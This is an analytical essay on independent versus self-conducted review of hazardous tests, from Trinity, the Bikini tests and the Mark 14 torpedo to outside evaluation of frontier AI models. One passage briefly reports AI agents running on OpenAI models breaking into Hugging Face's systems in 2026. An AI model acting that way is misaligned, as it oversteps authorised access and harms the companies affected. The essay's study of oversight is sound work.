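# Independent and self-conducted review of hazardous weapons and technology tests, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

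## What makes a review independent, and what it adds

A hazardous test is a trial of a weapon or technology that could harm people who have no part in it, such as exploding a nuclear device or, more recently, giving an AI model hacking tools to find out whether it can break into computers. Before the test, somebody judges whether it can go ahead, and afterwards somebody says what happened. A review is self-conducted if the organisation that runs the test, or gains from its success, makes these judgments itself. The alternative is an external review panel, drawn from outside the testing organisation. Such panels have existed for nuclear tests since 1946, and since about 2023 outside evaluators have done comparable work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

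Most of the people whom a test could harm cannot check the verdict on its safety, because the evidence is secret, too technical, or both. Even a government can be in that position. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the Australian coast in 1952. *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* (McClelland, Fitch and Jonas, 1985) concluded that Australia's government had to take the British assurances of safety on trust. Its own scientists lacked the information to examine them.

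Reviews can also answer different questions. Before a test, reviewers judge whether it is safe to run. At the Nevada Test Site, where the United States exploded nuclear weapons underground, a Containment Evaluation Panel reviewed the plan for each explosion in advance, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 report to the US Congress, *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. After a test, reviewers judge what it showed, as panels did at the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini Atoll and as evaluators do when they measure what an AI model can do. If a test goes badly, someone has to find out what went wrong, as the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research did in 2026 after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

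A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. Investigators who reconstruct an accident from the logs may have had no say in whether the test ran, and a panel that approves a firing plan has not judged whether the weapon works. On the question of safety, expert reviewers can estimate the risk, but they have no special standing to decide how much of it other people should bear. Members of the Nevada panel expressed their confidence in phrases such as "adequate degree of confidence", and no guideline specified whether this meant a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a leak. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that people who think testing is vital will accept a larger chance than people who oppose it.

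### The five respects of independence

Coming from outside does not make a reviewer independent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that AI companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Independence, as the word appears from here on, means freedom from the tested party in five respects:

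- Appointment: who picks the reviewers, and who can remove them. British authorities vetted the members of the Australian committee that was to judge the safety of British nuclear tests, as McClelland and colleagues found.
- Money: who pays the reviewers, and who could stop paying. A safety office at NASA, the US space agency, drew part of its funds from the Space Shuttle programme whose software it helped to check, according to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from the early 1990s.
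- Information: what the reviewers can see, and what they can measure for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts.
- Publication: who decides what the public learns, and when. Contracts between AI companies and evaluators can forbid the evaluators to publish confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026.
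- Authority: what happens if the reviewers say no. Reviewers with a veto can stop the test, while others only advise the person who decides. The Nevada panel's charter had it report to the Manager of Nevada Operations, an official of the Energy Department, which ran the test site.

Other fields have similar lists. The National Academies committee distinguished technical independence (the reviewers use their own people and tools and form their own understanding of the problem), managerial independence (they choose what to examine, how and when) and financial independence (somebody outside the programme controls their budget). The Mexico Declaration has eight principles for state auditors. As set out in PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence*, they include unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and financial autonomy. The principle on follow-up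 concerns recommendations and does not give auditors a veto.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a body to judge AI companies' safety commitments, offers a much shorter test: who can remove a member, and who pays them. Those two questions identify reviewers who depend on the tested party for their position or pay. But a panel could pass on both and still see only the documents the developer chose to hand over, so access to information should be a separate criterion.

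A panel can easily be independent in one respect and not in another. By the time of the British Mosaic tests of 1956, the Australian committee had an effective veto, yet McClelland and colleagues found that it did not get enough information to do its job. Reviewers need such information to know which test to stop. The NASA office reported to the head of its space centre, outside the Shuttle programme's chain of command, but part of its money still came from the programme. Assessors whom OpenAI invited in November 2026 can see unreleased models, but in many cases OpenAI approves each member of their teams and chooses which staff they may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected. A developer that wants credit for an outside review can grant independence in whichever respects are least inconvenient to it, so a reader learns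 very little from the word "independent" alone.

All five matter because of the reviewer's stake, meaning anything the reviewer gains or loses by the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the obvious stake, money, by recommending that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and notes that many frontier AI experts own shares in such companies. A less obvious stake is continued access, which remains even when no money changes hands. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

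### Lies, bias and shared blind spots

A false assurance is a verdict of "safe" or "successful" on a test that was neither. Some, but not all, false assurances come from dishonesty. The physicist Ernest Titterton, who came to chair the Australian committee, was prepared to conceal information from his own government when he believed this would suit the British, according to McClelland and colleagues. The useful measures against such a reviewer are those that catch liars: a second source of data, records kept by someone else, and penalties.

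Bias is harder to deal with because the biased reviewer is sincere. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), which discusses the financial scandals of the preceding years, argues that professionals often do not know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants seemed to believe their own slanted judgments. If so, the threat of punishment does little, because nobody involved thinks they are lying. Disclosure may not help much either. Management And Accounting Web, summarising an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reports their argument that readers who know of a conflict of interest cannot correct for it accurately, and that disclosing it may even make the auditor more biased.

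The remaining option is to remove the reviewer's stake in the result, which in company accounting would mean changing who hires the auditor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's troubles to audited organisations hiring, paying and sometimes firing their own auditors. Restricting what reviewers may consider is probably weaker. The Nevada panel's charter, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, kept cost, schedule and test objectives out of the review. This rule forbids members to trade safety openly against a deadline, but it can do little if the deadline influences their reading of the geology without their noticing.

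Honest reviewers with no stake in the result can still miss what the developer missed, because they learned the same methods and work from the same data. The National Academies committee warned that when the checking team uses the developer's software tools, an error in the tools can hide errors in the product. NASA has described problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station that surfaced well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. New tools and new ways of analysing the systems revealed more problems. Making the reviewers financially independent would not have revealed any of these. Shared blind spots are remedied by using reviewers with different instruments, training and measurements. Developers accept that outsiders can help with this, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against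 blind spots among the reasons for inviting them.

The word "embedded" is used for two different arrangements. The National Academies committee used it for the least independent one it knew, a checking team within the developer's company that reports to the same level of management as the builders and shares their checklists. The committee thought such a team could approve a faulty group decision without realising it. The embedded evaluators of 2026 are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Their separate employer is a real difference, but they too work daily alongside the people whose work they judge.

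### The case for self-review

The people who build a system usually know it best, so an in-house team does not have to spend months learning it. This saves time and money, and the National Academies committee counted it as the main benefit of keeping the check inside the company. The US Air Force also told the committee that the farther a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. Outside reviewers had a similar difficulty in the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood first planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI's own staff would presumably have had an easier time.

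Secrecy is also a legitimate concern, and sometimes an overriding one. Every outsider who studies a bomb design is one more person who could leak it. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to a rival.

The last argument is that whoever runs the test should answer for the harm it does, and outside approval can make it less clear who is responsible. The developer can blame the panel for approving the test, and the panel can blame the developer's data. McClelland and colleagues criticised the Australian committee for taking on responsibilities that properly belonged to the government. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a division of labour that would avoid this, in which internal teams carry out the risk assessment and third parties confirm or supplement it where appropriate. Even Kalkar and colleagues,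 who want far more outside verification, accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on what people use the system for.

These are good reasons for the developer to test first and to test thoroughly, but they don't help an outsider decide whether to believe the result. Outside review may also improve the developer's own. The Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team gave developers a significant incentive to do careful work.

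### How much a verdict of "safe" is worth

How far should an outsider's mind move on hearing that a test is safe? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. If nine tests in ten are safe, the odds of safety are 9 to 1 before anybody reviews anything. After a reviewer says "safe":

posterior odds of safety = prior odds × P("safe" | safe) / P("safe" | unsafe)

P("safe" | safe) is the share of safe tests that the reviewer passes, and P("safe" | unsafe), the rate of false assurance, is the share of unsafe tests that the reviewer passes. If a reviewer, even a distinguished one, passes every test, the ratio of the first to the second is 1, and the reviewer's verdict doesn't change the odds that a test is safe.

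The following numbers are invented. One test in ten is unsafe, and any reviewer passes 95% of the safe ones. The developer also passes 60% of the unsafe ones. Its approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, which takes them from 9 to 14.25, and the remaining risk is 1 in 15.25, or about 6.6%. An outside panel that passes only 15% of the unsafe tests multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.15. They rise to 57, and the risk falls to 1 in 58, about 1.7%. In a run of 1,000 tests the developer approves 855 safe and 60 unsafe ones, and the panel approves 855 safe and 15 unsafe ones. Both also stop 45 safe tests. (A real panel might well buy its lower rate of false assurance by stopping more safe tests than the developer would, and the example leaves this cost out.)

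The panel's advantage depends on seeing dangers that the developer missed. Suppose that in some tests the panel has only the developer's data and misses whatever the developer missed. Its overall rate of false assurance is then an average of 15% and 60%, weighted by how often each case occurs.

| Share of tests in which the panel has only the developer's data | Unsafe tests that the panel passes | Risk remaining after "safe" |
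|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.7% |
| A quarter | 26% | 3.0% |
| Half | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| Three quarters | 49% | 5.4% |
| All | 60% | 6.6% |

The bottom row is the extreme case, in which the panel adds nothing, even if its members are honest and nobody at the developer chose or paid them. Some of the developer's errors may come from reading ambiguous data too hopefully, and a disinterested panel could correct those from the same data. If 25 of the developer's 60 false assurances were errors of this kind and the panel caught them all, 35 would remain and the risk would be about 3.9%. Even an honest panel would miss those 35, because the data do not show the dangers involved.

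The same arithmetic applies to counting approvals. If the developer and the panel both say "safe" and their errors are independent, the risk drops to about 1.1%. If the panel has only repeated the developer's conclusion from the developer's data, the second approval adds nothing and the risk is still 6.6%.

In practice, outsiders do not know the 60% or the 15%. Unsafe tests may be rare, some of them do no visible harm, and a reviewer's record is seldom long enough to estimate either rate. The five respects are useful partly because an outsider who cannot measure how often a reviewer gives false assurance can still find out who chose the reviewer, who paid, and what the reviewer saw. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every published AI evaluation include this information, including the selection process, conflicts of interest, pay and level of access.

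Independence also cannot reduce false assurance below the rate caused by flaws in the available tests. For AI models, that rate may be high. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure an evaluation's results mean much outside the settings in which the evaluators ran it. A panel with all five freedoms but a poor test would still pass many unsafe models.

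## Developers judging their own tests, 1941–1945

A developer can test a weapon for years and miss a fault that its test instruments share. This happened to the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance with the Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. The Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the Mark 14, and from 1923 it had a monopoly on developing and producing American torpedoes. Submarine captains' complaints that the weapon didn't work went to the Bureau, which had approved it.

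The captains were right about three defects. The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than set. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed under a steel hull, sometimes fired too early or not at all. Its contact exploder, meant to fire on impact, often failed when the torpedo hit squarely. Much of the evidence comes from *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own history of the war, published in 1953. The chapter describes the testing frankly but treats the Bureau's motives more gently, attributing its slowness to misplaced confidence in its past work and denying any petty attempt to cover up errors.

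### What the tests left out

A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, so Newport arranged its tests to get each one back. A technical history from the Naval Submarine League puts much of the blame on this effort to save money. Newport replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid. The torpedo expelled the liquid at the end of its run so that the torpedo would float. The Bureau later enlarged the warhead from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of a stronger explosive, Torpex, and the exercise head no longer matched it. In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far under they went.

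Newport did measure depth on its own range, with a recorder inside the exercise head. But the recorder and the torpedo's depth control both worked out depth from water pressure. Water rushing past a torpedo lowers the pressure on parts of its skin, and both sensors sat at spots where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount. Suppose this makes the torpedo seem *e* feet shallower than it is. The depth control steers until its own reading matches the set depth, so:

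true depth − e = set depth, and therefore true depth = set depth + e

recorder's reading = true depth − e = set depth

The Mark 14 torpedo's depth control and depth recorder had the same error, so the torpedo ran too deep while its log showed the set depth. The error is zero in still water, so both instruments passed inspection in a tank. It grows with the square of the speed, which makes it almost twice as large at 46 knots, the torpedo's high speed, as at 33. The recorder was about as likely to show the set depth with this error as without it, so years of its readings were no evidence that the torpedo ran at the right depth. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, where the hole showed the depth directly. But nets drift in a current and hang unevenly, and when the two methods disagreed, the staff believed the recorder.

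The Bureau tested the magnetic exploder even less. On 8 May 1926 a torpedo fitted with it sank an old submarine with the first shot, and the Bureau never tested it destructively again before the war. Most of the later, non-destructive tests took place at one magnetic latitude. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field. Where the field points steeply downwards, as at Newport, this part changes sharply close to a ship's keel. Towards the equator, where much of the Pacific war took place, the field lies flatter and the signal is weaker and less well placed. The Bureau kept the device secret from the fleet until 1941 and issued a dummy version in its place, although Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders.

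An early warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In 1939, after Newport reported unexplained early explosions, the Bureau's chief sent a physicist to the station. In about a week he and his assistants found four causes, and he reported that the engineers were not using proper tests. The chief ordered corrections, but they proved inadequate. The physicist had access and was new to the problem, but Newport still decided when the fault was fixed.

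### How the faults hid one another

A torpedo running ten feet too deep often passed too far below the hull for its magnetic exploder to detect the ship, and the captain saw a miss. Until the depth error was fixed, nobody could tell whether the exploder worked. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might also run underneath and be set off there by the magnetic exploder, giving the captain no reason to question the depth control or the contact exploder.

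Newport's tests of October 1941 had indicated a depth error of four feet, but the Bureau did not tell the whole submarine force until April 1942. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Australia, then ran his own trial without the Bureau's approval. He risked his career by doing so, according to another article from the Naval Submarine League. On 20 June 1942, in Frenchman's Bay at Albany, the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a fishing net 850 yards away and cut the net at 25 feet. Over two days *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes, which ran an average of 11 feet too deep, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

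The Bureau rejected the result because of the torpedoes' trim, or balance, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The objection was fair, since a badly balanced exercise head can make a torpedo run deep. Lockwood had the head modified and repeated the trial. On 18 July the submarine *Saury* fired four more torpedoes set for 10 feet. One missed the net and three cut it at 21 feet, according to the history website WW2DB. The six holes in the net were better evidence than Newport's logs because the net measured depth without using water pressure. Newport tested again after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet to allow for an error of 10 feet.

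More torpedoes now reached their targets, and the exploder's faults began to show. It could fire as much as 50 feet short of the hull, and through a periscope this looked like a hit. Captains thought about 10% of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau estimated at most 2%. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disable the magnetic feature. The order did not cover Rear Admiral Ralph Christie's submarines in the South West Pacific, and he kept using the feature until December. Christie was a user with a stake in the design. He had been a torpedo design officer, and he feared that if everyone gave up on the magnetic exploder, it would be finished for the rest of the war.

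With the magnetic feature off, the torpedoes depended on the contact exploder. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker with its first two salvoes and then kept firing at the stationary ship. The captain claimed 12 hits from 15 torpedoes, but none exploded after those first salvoes. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found it in good condition. Lockwood, now in command there, had live torpedoes fired at a cliff, and his men took a dud apart. They also dropped ten warheads with dummy filling onto steel plates from 90 feet, hitting at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's running speed. Seven of the exploders failed. The Bureau's own tests against armour plate in Chesapeake Bay showed the same defect.

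The exploder failed because of the torpedo's speed. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, and a square hit pressed it sideways against its guides. The same mechanism had worked without trouble in an older torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. At the newer torpedo's speed of 46.3 knots, the forces nearly doubled, enough to bend the guide pins. Glancing hits produced less force, so the exploder did worst on the best-aimed shots. Lighter firing-pin parts solved the problem.

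The fleet made errors too. A mid-1943 report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor gave badly wrong figures: nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, with over 600 hits. The Bureau also had some grounds for suspecting the crews, because some captains hit with more than 60% of their shots and others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment. The Naval Submarine League's technical history suggests that submariners later exaggerated their own part in the repairs. Its main criticism of Newport is that the station refused to check complaints quickly, which it links to the station's isolation from other engineers. The German navy's torpedoes had almost the same three faults, and its torpedo establishment responded similarly. The navy court-martialled four senior officers.

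Admiral William Blandy, who headed the Bureau from 1941, eventually wrote to Newport that the failure discredited both organisations. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions. The developer still ran these tests, and laws separating weapons testers from developers came much later.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

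The scientists who built the atomic bomb had to judge one of its dangers without being able to test for it first. They exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread around the Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, as responding that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

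The argument against ignition compares two rates. Burning can spread only if, in each newly heated region of air,

heat produced by nitrogen fusion > heat lost by radiation

Nitrogen nuclei repel one another strongly, so they rarely fuse unless the air is extremely hot. Hot nuclei also lose energy to electrons, which radiate energy when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.

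Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They treated the full geometric size of the nuclei as the target for fusion and assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, all of it where the reaction occurred. They also checked whether hydrogen in steam from the oceans could increase the danger. Even on these assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

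The ratio of energy losses to gains, which LA-602 calls the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat over 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature. This would take the complete fission of about 1,500 kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A larger hot region would also lose additional energy, because light would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy.

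LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. It left open a remote chance that a more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. It also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through shock and contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

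The report dates from 1946, so nobody could have consulted it before the test. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, attributes the earlier checks to Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and later to Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, Bethe recalled that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem. Teller had raised the alarm and then helped to organise the check, which is to the credit of the project's internal criticism. But all three men belonged to the project, and secrecy kept outsiders from learning of the question. Hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

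A more precise figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, writing that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probability. LA-602 supports him to the extent that it contains no such number. Comparing heat gained with heat lost gives a probability only if someone also estimates how likely the comparison is to be wrong, and there is no sign that anyone did. Compton may have named a threshold that Buck mistook for a result, but the figure is poor evidence of what the physicists calculated. In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT revived the story with a "Compton constant", the probability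 that a race to build highly capable AI ends in humans losing control.

### Fallout and the decision to fire

Fallout was the more ordinary danger. On 7 May 1945 the Trinity team blew up about 100 tons of TNT containing dissolved radioactive material to see where the material went. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98% of it rose into the sky, far more than expected. About three weeks before Trinity, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote that he thought nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed. He was proved wrong when monitors found fallout on inhabited ranches after the Trinity test.

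Rather than rely on his opinion alone, the planners formed an evacuation unit of 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, and the base camp could take 450 people. The safety plan advised that no participant should knowingly receive more than 5 roentgens in one exposure, about what the US Energy Department now allows a worker in a year. Two days before the test, Hempelmann and two army doctors set a much higher ceiling of 75 roentgens over two weeks, and set the threshold for evacuation at a peak of 15 roentgens an hour. Local people knew nothing of these limits. The army had prepared a false story about an exploding ammunition dump, with a version about gas shells in case it had to evacuate people.

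No outsider could delay the Trinity test. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the bomb project, had ordered it for 16 July because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin. The plan was to fire at 4:00 a.m., when few people would be awake to see the flash, but it rained, which could have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding area. Jack Hubbard, the project's meteorologist, briefed Oppenheimer and Groves, and at about 4:45 he forecast that the weather at 5:30 would make a test possible but would not be ideal. The senior leaders accepted that time. Carr describes the delay as a sacrifice of secrecy for safety and diplomacy, which seems fair, but it lasted only 90 minutes and Groves kept his date. It is much less clear what would have happened if the rain had lasted all day. Hubbard and the doctors could advise, but they worked for the people who had set the deadline,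 and Groves was still complaining about Hubbard's forecasting in 1970.

### What a good outcome proves

The atmosphere did not ignite, and there is good physical reason to think it could not have. But the safe test is only weak evidence that the review was sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider had thought the physicists' review equally likely to be sound, leaving no risk, or careless, leaving a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. A careless review would still have been followed by a safe test nine times in ten. After the test, the outsider's confidence that the review was sound should rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53%. If the careless review had left a risk of three in a million, the change would be too small to notice.

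The Bureau of Ordnance made this mistake on a smaller scale when it concluded so much from the 1926 shot. An exploder that failed half the time would still have had a 50 percent chance of passing that test. The Mark 14 also kept sinking ships despite all three faults, which helped persuade the Bureau that its critics were exaggerating.

The two cases differ in whether a false assurance can be corrected. Crews usually survive a faulty torpedo and can report it, and users can test more torpedoes by firing them at a net. Even so, they did not get a working weapon until September 1943, 21 months into the American war. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have been left to correct the verdict, so the track record of such reviews can contain only successes. Later reviewers of particle colliders faced the same difficulty.

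That leaves the argument itself to judge. LA-602 does well by this standard, since its assumptions err towards danger and it identifies its own weak points. Any physicist can now check it, but in July 1945 neither a New Mexico rancher nor a physicist outside the project could have done so. Even if they had known of the question, they would have had to trust the project's answer.

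## Civilian panels at the Bikini tests, 1946

Operation Crossroads, the first atomic tests after Trinity, had reviewers from outside the task force that ran it. In July 1946 a joint Army and Navy task force exploded two bombs among 88 target ships and small craft in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. The first bomb, Able, fell from an aircraft on 1 July and burst in the air. The second, Baker, exploded 90 feet under water on 25 July. The Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board and the President's Evaluation Commission could advise the task force beforehand and reported on the results, but neither had a veto.

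### What the services stood to gain

Leaders of the Army Air Forces were convinced that air power had beaten Germany and Japan and that navies were becoming outdated, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), a collection of declassified documents. In September 1945 their commander, General Henry Arnold, asked for some of the surviving Japanese warships as targets for atomic bombs. Navy leaders thought ships could adapt, but they worried about the Navy's survival and wanted to measure the danger. How much of the fleet sank would affect both the airmen's case for spending money on bombers and the admirals' case for keeping ships.

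The services also competed over who would run the test. According to Joint Task Force One's *Technical Report of Operation Crossroads* (1946), a planning subcommittee discussed this at particular length. Its Army Air Forces members wanted General Groves, head of the bomb project, but the subcommittee decided that a naval officer should command because most of the work would be naval. The senior Navy member then proposed Vice Admiral Blandy, who had headed the Bureau of Ordnance during the torpedo failures. The Navy eventually supplied about 38,000 of the 42,000 people involved.

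The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had a plan for their own board to evaluate the results before President Truman approved the tests on 10 January 1946. Blandy's orders of 11 January described this board as a separate agency, directly responsible to the Joint Chiefs. In a reply to Senator Brien McMahon on 8 February, Truman said that he meant to have civilian advisers witness the tests. These dates don't quite fit a common account in which Blandy wanted an all-Navy evaluation board, McMahon objected, and Truman imposed civilian review to convince the public that the tests were objective. If Blandy did propose an all-Navy board, he had lost the argument by 11 January.

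McMahon's contribution was the second body, the President's Commission. He thought a group of able and impartial civilians would greatly increase public confidence. He did not oppose the tests, and in August 1945 he had told the Senate he would like to see an atomic bomb dropped on the Japanese ships. Blandy's orders did not require any civilians on the Joint Chiefs' board, so McMahon's letter may have influenced its membership too, but this is a guess.

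### Who sat on the two bodies

Both bodies had duties before the explosions as well as after them, as the Navy Department Library's *Operation Crossroads* explains.

| | Evaluation Board | President's Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose the civilians, and the Joint Chiefs chose the officers | The President |
| Members | Karl Compton, president of MIT (chairman); Bradley Dewey, a chemical manufacturer; Thomas Farrell, an engineer and former general; Generals Stilwell and Brereton; Admirals Hoover and Ofstie | Senators Hatch (chairman) and Saltonstall; Representatives Andrews and Holifield; Compton; Dewey; the physicist Edward Condon; W. S. Newell, a shipbuilder; Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised the Secretary of State |
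| Before the explosions | Be available to advise Blandy | Cooperate with the War and Navy Departments in conducting the tests |
| After the explosions | Evaluate the results for the Joint Chiefs, including what they implied for strategy | Study the tests and report to the President |
| Publication | Two short public reports, then a top-secret final report | Two short reports, which the White House released |

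The Board's instructions were to be guided "exclusively by its own judgment", and it elected its own chairman. Its members toured the target ships and watched the Able test from an aircraft 20 miles away. They wrote in their final report that they had received every facility for their work (in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report*, 1947). The Commission joined the Board's conferences and inspection trips.

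Access to data was less complete. The Board gave the task force a long list of questions, and by November 1946 there were still no figures for several of them, such as how long damaged ships would take to repair. The Board also asked how much plutonium had stayed in the water after Baker. The task force's technical report gave the share, 10 to 50%, but left out the amount because the bomb project kept it secret.

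Both bodies were less detached than the word "civilian" suggests. Four of the Board's seven members were serving officers in the services that ran the test, and Farrell had been deputy commander of the bomb project. The two bodies did not try to coordinate their conclusions, but because Compton and Dewey sat on both, their reviews were not fully independent of each other.

The Commission also lost its most critical member before the first explosion. J. Robert Oppenheimer asked at a briefing in March whether tests on models could provide the same information, and the task force's officers answered that models could not duplicate a ship's structure. He then wrote to Truman that model tests and simple laboratory methods would be useful, that the chosen type of bomb might be a dud, and that the effect on ships was trivial because the weapon's main use was against cities. He resigned a few days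 later. The Commission's duty was to cooperate in conducting the tests, which left little role for a member who doubted their value.

On 22 March, Truman postponed the tests by about six weeks. The task force said members of Congress needed to finish their legislative work before travelling to watch, while the National Security Archive attributes the delay to a clash with United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy. Neither reason concerned safety. The Navy had already moved the 167 people of Bikini to another atoll on 7 March. They thought they could return after the tests, but later explosions left their islands virtually uninhabitable.

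### Arranging the targets

The number of ships sunk would depend partly on where the task force anchored them. Blandy told the Commission that he would cluster them closely, because blast weakens quickly with distance and the bomber might miss. The aim was for damage to range from sinking to almost none, with most ships still afloat so that their instruments could be recovered. This was a sensible way to measure the bomb's effects at different distances, but no fleet ordinarily anchors like this, so the number of ships sunk would be a poor guide to what a bomb would do to a real fleet. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed the tests, made a similar point before they took place.

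The ships' loads also mattered, because fuel and ammunition on board can burn or explode. The Navy had reason to prefer lightly loaded ships and the Army Air Forces had reason to prefer full ones, so this was a natural subject for outside advice. On 2 April 1946 Compton sent Blandy suggestions about the oil, petrol and ammunition in certain target ships, and about the instruments. The Board's final report mentions this exchange without describing the suggestions or how far Blandy accepted them.

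The Able bomb missed its aiming point by 710 yards, and the services disagreed about the cause. Colonel Cy Betts, an observer from the bomb project, wrote to his superior that an Army Air Forces general planned to use photographs to prove that the aircraft had been in the right place and that the bomb was a poor one. Groves may have contributed to the error by not sharing complete information on how the bomb fell. Nobody has fully explained the miss, and the Board did not try to settle the argument. Its first report mentioned the miss briefly. Only the final report explained how the miss affected the results, by leaving four ships close to the explosion instead of the planned ten.

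### The damage to the ships

The Able test sank five vessels. Journalists watched from ships 20 miles away, too far to feel the shock wave, and many treated the bomb as virtually a dud. Blandy emphasised how many ships were still afloat. Colonel Herbert Gee, who worked for Groves, wrote that this amused his whole group of observers, because they could see through their field glasses that superstructures were badly damaged, even on the largest ship.

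The Board's first report supported Gee, finding that major warships within half a mile had badly wrecked superstructures and would unquestionably have been out of action. Figures from Joint Task Force One show that the count of sunken ships was misleading. Able sank five of 88 ships, or about 6%, but it sank five and immobilised six of the 18 that were at least partly within 1,000 yards of the explosion, or 61%. For Baker, the equivalent figures were nine sunk and five immobilised out of 19, or 74%.

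In a later message the Board overstated the lethal range of Able's radiation. It declared that radiation from the initial flash would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile (1,760 yards), leaving the ships inoperative. The task force took 400 roentgens as a lethal dose and put the range of that dose at about 1,350 yards for an exposed person. The Board's final report gave more cautious figures, with deaths at distances of more than 1,000 yards and some casualties possible at 2,000.

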